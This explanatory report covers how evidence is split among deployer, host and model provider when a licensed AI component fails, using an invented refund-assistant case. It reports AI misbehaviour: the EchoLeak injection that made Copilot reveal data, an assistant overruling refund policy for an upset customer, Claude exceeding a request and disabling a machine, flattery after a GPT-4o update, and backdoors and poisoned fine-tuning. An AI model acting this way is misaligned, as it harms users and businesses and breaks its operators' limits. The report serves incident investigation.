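# Who holds the evidence when a licensed AI component fails

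## What evidence does an AI failure leave, and what changes when the model is licensed?

Many companies that offer an AI product license the language model inside it, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They then add their own instructions, data and software. If the product fails, more than one organisation holds the records that could explain the failure, whereas a company that trains its own model and runs the product itself holds them all.

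An invented case shows what is at stake. An online clothes shop has a refund assistant on its website: a language model that reads a customer's request, looks up the order and can send money back. Shop policy allows refunds for 30 days. Over one weekend the assistant refunds 340 purchases, most of them several months old, and on Monday the accounts department notices. Whoever investigates, for the shop or for a public authority, has four questions to answer:

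- What happened? Which requests came in, what did the assistant look up, and what did it pay?
- Which component caused it: the model, the shop's instructions, the order database, the payment software, or a customer who had found a trick and shared it?
- Will it happen again?
- Who else is exposed?

The shop can list the payments from its bank statements. The cause is harder to find, but the shop needs it to tell whether the failure could happen again and whether other businesses are affected. If a shop employee mistyped the refund period, correcting the typo fixes the problem and no other business is at risk. If an update to the model made it approve undue refunds when customers insist, the shop cannot fix the model, and other businesses whose assistants use it may be losing money too.

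### The records

Run-time records are whatever the companies involved save while the system is working: the model's prompts and outputs, calls to tools such as the payment system, the documents the assistant retrieves, settings and timestamps. They include the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the shop writes and its software sends with every customer's message. Investigators use run-time records to establish what happened and often to narrow down the cause. If the retrieved policy page gives 300 days instead of 30, they have more or less found the cause.

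Training records include the training data, any later fine-tuning data used to adapt the model to particular uses, the reward signals (scores that push a model towards some answers and away from others), the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the training logs. They help to explain why a model responds to a request as it does. An investigator who compares the records of two versions may also find that an update introduced the behaviour, which matters to every customer who received that update.

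A model's internals are its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and activations are the values the model calculates from them while handling a particular request. With both, an investigator can replay a refund request, examine which parts of it influenced the payment, and look for the same weakness in requests that no customer has sent yet.

### Matching causes to records

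*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out a framework for deciding which records an investigator needs after an incident involving an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools, as the refund assistant does. The framework borrows from the "human factors" methods of aviation and other safety-critical industries, which trace an accident from an individual's slip back to the practices of the organisation behind it. It includes three kinds of cause.

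System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so a single one can cause a whole class of incidents. Ezell and colleagues list four: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and scaffolding, which is the code that assembles the model's inputs and passes its outputs to tools. One of their examples is a training update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. Another is a May 2025 edit to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

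Contextual factors are specific to the deployment: the task definition, the agent's tools, and the information it received. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but falls back on generic advice whenever a rate limit blocks the lookup, so its answers get worse although the model has not changed.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, and they arise from system and contextual factors. The framework divides them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. The refund assistant might have overlooked the order date, processed the date correctly but misapplied the policy, given a customer's insistence more weight than the rule, or produced a refusal and then issued the payment command anyway. Ezell and colleagues use these labels for observable flaws in behaviour, without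 assuming that the system has a human-like mind.

They ask for three kinds of information to test for these causes. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model, filters and parsing code. System documentation should give the exact version and settings, with a change log for each new version. If the incident is severe enough, investigators should also get access to the scaffolding code or the model itself, so that they can re-run the incident under the original conditions. Tool information should cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, its state before and after, and any errors it returned.

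Among these records, tool information helps identify only contextual factors, and change logs only system factors. The model's outputs and its reasoning trace, the text that some models produce while working through a task, bear on all three kinds of cause. That makes the trace attractive evidence, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect the process that produced the answer.

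Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the victim. Using the public advisories, they could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter it as a system factor, but they could not determine the cognitive error. Either the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it distinguished them and complied anyway. Those two faults might well need different repairs, and an investigator would want the logs and reasoning traces, which the advisories left out, to tell them apart.

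The framework has a gap for present purposes. Ezell and colleagues address most of their recommendations to "developers and deployers" together and do not divide the records between the two. In the refund case the division looks roughly like this:

| Possible cause of the wrong refunds | Kind of factor | Record that would test it | Where the record originates if the model is licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
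| Training feedback favoured agreeing with customers | System | Training records, change log of the model | Company that trained the model |
| System prompt gives the wrong refund period | System | System prompt and its edit history | Shop |
| Scaffolding drops the order date before the model receives it | System | Logs of each software component | Shop |
| Order database returns a wrong date | Contextual | Tool calls, tool errors | Shop or its database supplier |
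| A customer's message contains a trick | Contextual | User prompts | Shop's website, then the servers that run the model |
| Model receives the right date and policy and approves anyway | Cognitive error | Full input and output, reasoning trace, a re-run on the same version | Shop and server operator for the logs, company that trained the model for the version |

Licensing therefore divides the system factors between the shop and the company that made the model. That company keeps the training data and learning methods, while the system prompt and most of the scaffolding belong to the shop. In the case in the last row, a shop with good logs can establish that the model had everything it needed and still approved the refund, but the reason may be in records that the shop has never had.

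### The parties

The model provider is the company that trains a model and licenses it or sells access to it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or in its own operations, here the shop. The host is the company whose servers run the model. It may be the model provider, a cloud company or the deployer, and the choice of host affects who holds the run-time records. The user is the person who types the request.

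The EU's AI Act complicates the vocabulary. It defines a "provider" as the company that develops a finished AI system, or a general-purpose model, and puts it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" as whoever uses a system under their own authority. A software firm that built refund assistants on a licensed model and sold them to shops would be their provider, even though it had not trained the model.

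Each of these parties knows something different. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study with funding from Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) write that developers know the limits and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. The businesses that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. The final users know their own purposes best but may never hear of limitations that others further up the supply chain have already found. Reed and colleagues give commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason why knowledge of risks is not passed on. They add that some risks arise only when two companies' technologies interact. Better disclosure alone would not prevent these, because neither company had anything to disclose.

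Ezell and colleagues cite a small incident from 2024. Buck Shlegeris had written a wrapper that let Anthropic's Claude model run commands on a computer. He asked it to connect to another machine on his network, and it went on to make changes that left that machine unusable. A full account of why the agent went beyond the request would have required information about both Shlegeris's wrapper and Anthropic's training of the model.

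Licensing a model creates a split arrangement, in which the model provider and the deployer are different organisations. An integrated developer, by contrast, trains the model, runs it and operates the product built on it. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's support assistant on Instagram into resetting other people's passwords. Because the assistant was Meta's own system on Meta's own platform, Meta could look for the fault without asking another company for the assistant's logs.

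The distinction applies to products more than to companies. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the public and licenses its GPT models to other businesses. Anthropic and Google also do both. If ChatGPT gives harmful advice, OpenAI has the training records, the scaffolding and any conversations it has kept. If a shop's assistant built on the same GPT model makes a wrong payment, OpenAI has the same training records but not the shop's software or order database.

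### How often the model comes from another company

AI agents on the market usually run on another company's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the 30 relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine explicitly let customers choose among model providers, so an investigator would first have to find out whose model was in use at the time. The Index's *Further Details* page calls the resulting chain of model provider, agent builder and deployment "accountability fragmentation".

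*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of AI incidents, examined whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems went on to cause. It collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and kept the 1,901 in which a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident. In half of those, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

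For each incident, they coded who had deployed the system and who had provided it, following the AI Act's definitions. They also coded an "upstream provider", the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. Under the instructions, coders identify that component first and then its supplier, because the product in the headline may not be the part at fault. In the refund case, the upstream provider would be the model provider if the model failed, or the database supplier if the order database failed.

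Two language models coded the incidents from the incident records and the news articles they cite. One coded everything and the other coded a 10% sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, so the deployer, the party closest to the harm, was harder to identify from press coverage. The model that coded everything was also compared with a human coder on 100 incidents, and their agreement across all labels was 0.92.

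Allmendinger and colleagues do not report the share of the 1,901 incidents in which the provider and deployer were different organisations. They do report that companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Because these are rates within each role, they don't show how many incidents had a separate provider and deployer. The labels are public, so someone could calculate the share, but it would need care. For example, a student who received a threatening message from Google's Gemini counts as a private user, and that incident has no deployer.

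The study's figure for upstream providers needs similar caution. The main analysis leaves out component suppliers, and including them adds only 53 incidents, mostly through Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Those are only the incidents that enter the sample because a supplier files with the SEC, so the low count doesn't show that licensing is rare. The study treats OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three main sources of licensed models for agents, as private companies outside the sample. News reports also leave out suppliers. When a warehouse robot at Amazon punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018 and put 24 workers in hospital, the coders had to record the robot's maker as unknown. An article about the failure of a shop's AI assistant can just as easily omit whose model it used.

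An older, smaller study comes closer to the missing number. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, one of the three databases that Allmendinger and colleagues later used. Developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of the incidents, and the database identified neither in 9.4%. The remaining 46% or so includes both incidents with two different organisations and incidents where only one of the two is named, so the share with two different, identified organisations is at most about 46%. The database's "developer" can be the maker of a part or of the whole system, so the term covers model providers. Richards and colleagues caution that the collection depends on media reports, almost all in English, and does not represent AI harms in general. Tesla crashes account for 41 of the incidents with a single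 responsible company.

They also looked for public responses from the companies involved, but found none for incidents in which a business other than the developer had deployed a language model, a type they listed as typical. One developer did respond after its sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than it had advertised. Its spokesperson pointed to the customers, saying they had been able to tailor the model to their own practice. To check whether tailoring was the cause, an investigator would need both the hospital's settings and the developer's test results.

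## Who keeps the run-time records under each kind of licence?

Every message to the refund assistant passes through the shop's software and then the host's servers, and each company decides separately what to save. One of the 340 refunds illustrates which records can exist. On Saturday evening, a customer asks for a refund on a coat she bought seven months ago.

### One refund, step by step

The shop's software first assembles the context window, the complete text that the model will receive. It contains the system prompt, the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the refund policy page, which the software has just retrieved. The shop can record this text before sending it, and the host can record it on arrival. If neither does, the text usually disappears with the request, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun,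 2026), a proposed procedure for investigating AI incidents. A shop that has saved only the parts may be unable to reconstruct the full text, for example, if someone has since edited the policy page or the software cut the order date to fit a length limit.

The host then runs the model on accelerators, the specialised chips that large models need. The chips calculate the activations and a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far to avoid recalculating them for every new word. Only the host could record these values, and the chips may overwrite them before the request finishes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovering them "largely aspirational" unless the host installed recording tools before the incident.

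Hosts keep some of the cache a little longer because the next request in a conversation begins with the same text. OpenAI may store it for up to 24 hours on the machine that handled the request, and Google deletes its cached data within 24 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Losing the activations matters less if someone has kept the exact text and the weights, since a re-run should produce much the same values.

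Next the model writes some reasoning and a tool call, a short structured text for retrieving the customer's order. The model can't open the order database itself, so the shop's software reads the call, looks up the order and sends the result to the host in a second request. The model then writes another tool call, this time to the payment system, and the shop's software sends the payment confirmation back in a third request. One refund therefore produces three requests, and the shop could have logged all of them.

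Web search and code execution often run on the host's machines, so the shop sees only what the host returns. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a 30-day retention limit for files and other data from its code-execution tool. If the model uses another company's tool server, that company's retention policy applies, and the investigator has to ask that company for records too.

Finally the host returns the answer, and the website tells the customer that her money is on its way. Cloud companies offer to save each request and response in the shop's own storage, but Google leaves this off by default, and so does Amazon Web Services (AWS) on Bedrock, its platform for renting models. Even when logging is on, the Bedrock log misses calls made through one of the platform's web addresses for requests, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

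Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that company logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the configuration. For the coat refund, such a log would contain the customer's message and the assistant's reply, but not the policy text that the model received.

### How long the host keeps its copy

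Hosts keep prompts and outputs mainly to detect misuse, such as attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Their retention periods appear in OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring, and Microsoft's page on data privacy. Microsoft's page was last updated in October 2025, and the other terms are as of late 2026.

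| Service and model | What the host stores by default | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Prompts and responses in abuse logs; also a stored copy of each response on the Responses API | Abuse logs up to 30 days; stored responses at least 30 days |
| Anthropic's API, most Claude models | Prompts and outputs | 30 days at most, with exceptions |
| Anthropic's API, Claude Fable and Mythos | All prompts and outputs | 30 days |
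| AWS Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | – |
| AWS Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days |
| AWS Bedrock, OpenAI's proprietary models | Traffic that a classifier has flagged | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Prompts that a classifier has flagged | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" such as Claude Fable and recent GPT models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
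| Microsoft Azure, OpenAI's models | A sample of suspicious prompts and outputs | No period given |

Most of these figures are maximums, so an investigator can't rely on finding a record on day 29. Anthropic's pages differ on how long it keeps records. The commercial policy commits the company to deletion within 30 days, while its technical documentation describes conversation content as not retained by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models.

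Under zero data retention, a contract setting that usually needs the host's approval, the host does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the content of a flagged session for up to two years. At OpenAI, the setting does not cover features that must store data to work, such as saved conversations and agents, and these keep their data until the customer deletes it. A shop that built its assistant on one of these features may have more evidence than it would expect from its contract.

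In 2026 the hosts began to limit zero retention for their strongest models. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for what it calls Covered Models, currently the Fable and Mythos families, because some attacks can be detected only across many requests. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed automated checks across interactions that are meant to leave zero retention intact. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a given model from particular customers. As a side effect, a shop that uses Claude Fable normally leaves a month of evidence with its host, while one that uses an older Claude model under zero retention leaves almost none.

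The hosts also restrict which employees can read what they store:

- Anthropic allows a small group of approved reviewers to read Covered Model data through a controlled process, for example after a classifier has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each access.
- AWS may have its own staff review flagged Fable traffic, and does not pass it to Anthropic.
- Google Cloud lets authorised employees assess flagged prompts. For most Gemini models, customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from the logging altogether.
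- Microsoft requires a manager's approval and a secure workstation, and its reviewers look up individual requests.

These companies designed the rules to catch customers who abuse a model, not models that make mistakes for honest customers. A polite request for a late refund would probably not trigger a misuse classifier. In that case, the longer retention periods for flagged content would not apply to the coat case, and a host that stores only flagged traffic would have no copy of the request.

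An investigator also needs the terms that applied on the day of the incident. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, June 2026) reported that customers had to agree to send Fable prompts and outputs to Anthropic for human review. AWS now calls that setting "legacy" and states that it shares no content with model providers. The published terms for Google's platform conflict. Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic tells them that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

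### Five arrangements

The table below shows what each party holds if it keeps all the records it can. The deployer has the "run-time records" listed in its column only if it logs them itself.

| Arrangement | Deployer | Host | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated developer's own product | Run-time records, training records and internals, all in one company | Same company | Same company |
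| Direct use of the provider's API | Run-time records from its own software, including tool results | Prompts and outputs for a limited time, or none under zero retention | Same company as the host; also training records and internals |
| Provider's model on a cloud company's platform | As above | Prompts and outputs on the cloud company's terms | Training records and internals; usually no run-time records if the cloud company operates the model |
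| Proprietary model inside the customer's environment | All run-time records; possibly a copy of the weights that it can't inspect | Same as the deployer | Training records and internals; run-time records only if the contract provides for them |
| Downloaded open weights | All run-time records and the weights | The deployer, or a company that rents it servers | Training records; often no knowledge of the deployment |

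An integrated developer's records have time limits too. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after a user deletes it in its own Claude app.

Under the third arrangement, the company that sends the bill may not be the one that runs the model. On Bedrock, AWS runs each provider's models in accounts that the provider cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. When a shop rents an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft processes its prompts and does not make them available to OpenAI. If the same shop switches to Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's model platform on Azure, Microsoft still bills it but Anthropic operates the model, so an investigator would need to ask Anthropic for the prompts. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a choice between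 Azure's servers and Anthropic's own. With the Azure option, retained prompts stay on Azure, while classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's systems.

In the fourth arrangement, a provider licenses a closed model to run on the customer's own servers. Because the customer hosts the model itself, no outside company has a second copy of the prompts unless the contract requires one. The customer also has the weights on its premises, but if the provider encrypts them or forbids inspection, the customer can run the model but cannot study its internals.

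With open weights the deployer can do both. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish between deployers that rent servers from a cloud company and those that use their own hardware. In the first case, they say, a host receives usage data. In the second, hosts could be many small organisations or private individuals, so collecting usage data on any scale would be difficult. That would make it hard for a government to find out how widely a fault has spread. But the shop investigating its own refunds has all the run-time records it chose to keep, though not the training records.

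### Reasoning that the deployer cannot read

The reasoning text could show whether the assistant overlooked the coat's order date or noticed it and made an exception. With many licensed models, the deployer never receives that text. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and on some models only if the customer asks for it. The response also includes a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends this back unchanged with the next request so the model can continue from where it stopped.

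Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. OpenAI also offers encrypted reasoning. A post on its developer forum, *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, shows how to request it when OpenAI stores nothing and how to attach it to the next request.

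A summary can lose important details. Suppose the full text reads, "The order is seven months old and the limit is 30 days, but she is upset, so I'll make an exception." A summary might record only that the model reviewed the order and decided to give a refund. The shop could then no longer tell whether the model had missed the date or overruled the policy. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Anthropic stated that a different model writes the summary. The summary is therefore a second-hand account of the reasoning trace, and Ezell and colleagues warned that the trace itself may mislead.

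Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, saves each session to the user's disk. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna, a user, describes looking there for the model's reasoning. He found no text, only a 600-character signature containing an encrypted copy of the reasoning, and Anthropic has the key.

Now suppose the shop uses a Claude model under zero data retention and saves every response in full. Once Anthropic has answered, the only copy of the complete reasoning behind the coat refund is an encrypted block in the shop's log. The shop can't read the block because it doesn't have the key, which Anthropic holds, and Anthropic has no copy of the block to decrypt.

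The two companies would have to cooperate to read the encrypted reasoning. The shop must have saved the block, which it may not have done if its software logs only readable text. It must then send the block to Anthropic, which must still have the right key and agree to decrypt the block and release the result. If the shop returned the block through the normal API, Anthropic's servers would make the reasoning available to the model, but the shop would get only a new answer, with another summary at best. Anthropic's 2025 documentation told customers who needed full reasoning to contact its sales team. An arrangement made after the incident might not cover blocks from before it.

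Without zero retention, the shop could be in the same position about a month later, once Anthropic has deleted its own copy. On Bedrock, AWS is also involved, so the investigator would first have to find out whether AWS or Anthropic can decrypt the block.

### Matching two companies' logs

A request identifier is a unique code for one call to the model. If the shop stores it beside the order number, the host can find the matching entry without searching by time or wording. Microsoft's reviewers use request identifiers to retrieve stored prompts. For Claude in Foundry, Anthropic tells customers to give its support team two codes, the "request-id" and one from Azure's gateway, so staff can trace the request through both companies' systems.

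The coat refund has at least three identifiers, one for each request. The decision to pay came in the response to the second request, so if the shop saved only the last identifier, the host would find the closing message instead of that decision. A shop that saved no identifiers could try to match the requests by time, account and text. Under zero retention, the host has no text to match, but it may still have an identifier, a classifier score or a billing entry showing that the request took place.

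An identifier links two records of the same call, but it can't recover anything either company has deleted. It also doesn't fully identify the model. A log entry on AWS Bedrock includes the request identifier, the time and a model name, which can contain a release date. On Foundry the customer can choose any name for a deployment, so the logs might contain only the name "refund-bot". The shop would need its own record of which model that name referred to on that Saturday.

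### What to collect first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime follow an "order of volatility": they copy memory before disks, because memory vanishes when the machine loses power. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the shortest-lived evidence to the longest-lived:

1. Accelerator memory, with the activations and key-value cache.
2. The assembled context window.
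3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit.
4. The working memory of the host's servers and of the agent software.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing.
6. The store of documents that the assistant searches.
7. Saved records of the agent's actions, and any memory it keeps between tasks.
8. Checkpoints and weights.
9. Training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

Their rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would explain more. For the shop on Monday morning, the evidence at levels one to four is gone unless someone set up recording in advance. The shop should export its logs and copy the refund policy page before anyone corrects the page.

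Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a conflict they call the volatility–reachability inversion. Weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of the cause, but the model provider usually holds them, while the company that first notices the harm has the short-lived records. In their invented example, a financial firm's licensed assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product. The firm can collect its logs, prompts and tool calls, and the provider can add the weights and fine-tuning data. A regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

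Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that the proposal has not yet been tested on a body of real investigations. Retention contracts can also disrupt its sequence. A host's request log, at level five, may be set for deletion in 30 days, while a policy page, at level six, may stay the same for years. An investigator would do better to ask every company for its deletion dates and start with the earliest. The EU's AI Act also affects level five because it requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

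### After an hour, a month and a year

The evidence left by the coat refund depends on the licence. This example assumes that the shop keeps customers' messages, the assistant's final answers and payment records for two years, but does not save the assembled prompts, tool results or reasoning. The shop either uses OpenAI's Responses API with default settings or runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers and keeps the model file. The example also assumes that no classifier flags the request and no law or court order extends the retention deadlines.

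| Time since the refund | OpenAI's API, default settings | Open weights on the shop's servers |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Shop: message, answer, payment. OpenAI: prompts and responses, possibly cached key-value data, and the model with its training records | Shop: message, answer, payment, weights. Original developer: any training records it has kept |
| 31 days | Shop: unchanged. OpenAI: no abuse log; perhaps the stored responses, since 30 days is their minimum; the model and training records | Unchanged |
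| One year | Shop: unchanged. OpenAI: training records and that version of the model, if it has kept them | Unchanged, if the original developer still has its training records |

If the shop used the API and failed to save its prompts, OpenAI may still have them for about four weeks. If the shop ran an open-weight model, the prompts were lost on Saturday evening, because no other company received them. However, a shop with open weights can reconstruct the prompt as best it can and run it on exactly the same model a year later. An API customer can do that only if OpenAI still offers the version that approved the refund.

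## What can an investigator conclude without the training records or the model internals?

An investigator with only the deployer's records can usually find out what the assistant received and what it did, and can often rule out the deployer's own prompt, documents and software as the cause. If none of those explains the failure, the fault lies in the model or in how the host ran it, and the deployer's records rarely narrow it down further.

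### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort AI investigations by the evidence that the investigator can get:

- **White-box access** covers the model internals and the training records. The model provider normally has it.
- **Grey-box access** covers the deployment records only: logs, system prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and the configuration of the agent software. A company that deploys a licensed model normally has it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this the most common position, and the one from which people most often notice an incident first.
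- **Black-box access** covers inputs, outputs and whatever else an outsider can observe, such as response times. A regulator usually starts here.

Real cases don't always fit these levels. A deployer that fine-tuned a licensed model through the provider's API has the fine-tuning data but not the weights. If the deployer downloaded an open-weight model instead, it has the weights without the training data.

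### The financial adviser

Dehghantanha and Homayoun follow their invented case of the financial firm through a whole investigation. The firm's licensed assistant can search a document store, read customers' histories and execute transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it steers clients towards the fraudulent product, and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. An attacker may have planted examples in the fine-tuning data ("poisoning" it), corrupted a document in the store or hidden an instruction in the assistant's input. The cause could instead be a model update or a weak transaction check.

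| Phase | Model provider | Firm | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Can add the weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Logs, prompts, customer histories, documents, tool calls, results of the policy checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preservation | Copies and digitally signs the weights and fine-tuning data | Freezes the document store and exports timestamped logs | Keeps transcripts and the reported version name, then learns that the model has changed |
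| Analysis | Links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples | Finds that the suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and that the policy checks ran as configured | Shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but not whether the model or its inputs caused it |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

The firm then files an incident report that combines its own findings with the provider's and grades each claim separately.

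The provider is the most confident because it can examine the suspected cause directly. The firm can rule out its own components one by one, but it has to infer what happened inside the model. The regulator works with a surrogate, a second model that imitates the original's answers. Its findings apply to the original only if the imitation is good, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun know of no established way to express how uncertain such findings are.

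These grades come from an invented case and an untested framework, and they depend on the cause that the scenario assumes. If a corrupted document had caused the bad advice, the firm could have removed it and seen the advice stop, and the provider would not have found the cause in its training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an inversion in which the best evidence of the cause is the hardest for the harmed party to reach. This inversion therefore applies to faults in the model, but much less to faults in the deployer's own system.

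### Three causes with the same symptom

Poisoned fine-tuning data, a corrupted document or an unannounced model update could each make the assistant recommend the fraudulent product in the same words. Nobody could tell from the transcript which of these was the cause, and telling any two causes apart takes a test specific to that pair.

To tell whether poisoned training data or a corrupted document caused the failure, the firm can re-run the saved requests on the same model with a clean copy of the document. If the assistant still recommends the product, the suspect document isn't necessary for the failure. If it stops, the document matters but may not be the whole cause, because it might contain the trigger for a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker gives a model and that appears only when the input contains the trigger. The firm can check for this by giving the suspect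 document to an unrelated model. If that model also recommends the product, the document is probably enough by itself to cause the failure.

To tell whether a corrupted document or a model update caused the bad advice, the firm needs a complete input from before the trouble began, including the retrieved text, and the answers the model gave then. It sends exactly the same input again. If the advice used to be sound and is now consistently bad, the model or its settings must have changed, because the input still contains the old versions of the documents.

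It is harder for the firm to tell whether poisoned data or an update caused the behaviour, since both faults are on the provider's side. If the provider still offers the old and new versions, the firm can compare them on the same inputs. This shows whether the behaviour began with the update, but the update may have introduced the poisoned data. Only the provider can check what it trained the new version on. The provider can also look for changes that involve no training, such as a switch to a compressed copy of the model or a routing error that sends requests to a badly configured server.

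### How many replays are enough?

Most of these tests rely on replay, or sending a recorded input through the system again. The same input can produce different answers because a language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, favouring the more likely ones. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but even the lowest temperature doesn't guarantee identical answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, tested commercial services at that setting and, on most of them, easily found inputs whose first output token varied when they were sent repeatedly.

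Suppose the coat refund request goes wrong in 2% of runs. The chance that *n* independent replays all show no failure is 0.98ⁿ, which is 67% for 20 replays and 13% for 100. An investigator who sees no failure in 20 replays has therefore learned very little. They need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, since 1 − 0.98^149 ≈ 0.95. The number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so a failure in 10% of runs takes 29 replays and one in 0.1% takes 2,995.

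Testing a suspected cause takes more runs than it takes to see the failure once. Say the shop replays the request 149 times with the original policy page and gets three wrong refunds, then 149 times with a corrected page and gets none. If the page made no difference, all three failures would still occur with the original page about one time in eight. If there were five failures with the original page and none with the corrected one, that chance would be about 3%, but at a 2% failure rate the shop should expect to need about 250 replays with each page.

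The failure rate also has to be the rate for the input being tested. If 2% of all refund requests go wrong, a few requests may fail every time while the rest never do. In that case, 149 replays of a request that never fails would find nothing, but replaying 149 different requests from the log would probably find a failure.

Tools and documents also complicate a replay. By Monday the order database shows the coat as refunded, someone may have corrected the policy page, and a live payment system might pay the customer again. The investigator therefore has to disconnect the real tools and supply their recorded results. Even then, a replay from the beginning can fail if the model writes a slightly different database query, because there is no recorded result for it. It is easier to replay only the request that led to the decision to pay, which already contains the original order lookup. This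 requires the shop to have saved the full text of that request and settings such as the temperature.

None of this helps much if the provider has retired the version that failed. If its successor completes 149 replays without a failure, those replays suggest that the successor fails in less than about 2% of runs. They are weak evidence about the old version, because the update may have removed the fault, or the fault may never have been in the model. A failure on the successor is more useful because it shows that customers are still at risk.

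### Was it the same model?

Even when the version name hasn't changed, the investigator can't be sure the model is the same. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model and configuration that produced it. Their definition also includes the state of the document store and the serving system. The EU's AI Act does not yet define such a mechanism.

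Without attestation, outsiders can test for changes themselves. Chauvin and colleagues do this with the unstable inputs described above. If two first tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny change to the model can shift how often each one appears, so a user records those frequencies and checks them again later. Finding suitable inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services. Such monitoring could help detect faults like the 2025 infrastructure bugs that Chauvin and colleagues cite, which degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

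Other tests compare a service with a trusted reference. *KBF* (2026) checks whether a company reselling access to a provider's model has secretly substituted a cheaper one. It asks both the reseller and the provider's official API factual questions chosen for their stable answers. In its tests, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms on 16 controls without a substitution. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses an authentic copy of the model on the investigator's own computer as the reference. Investigators can run such a copy of an open-weight model but not of a closed one such as Claude.

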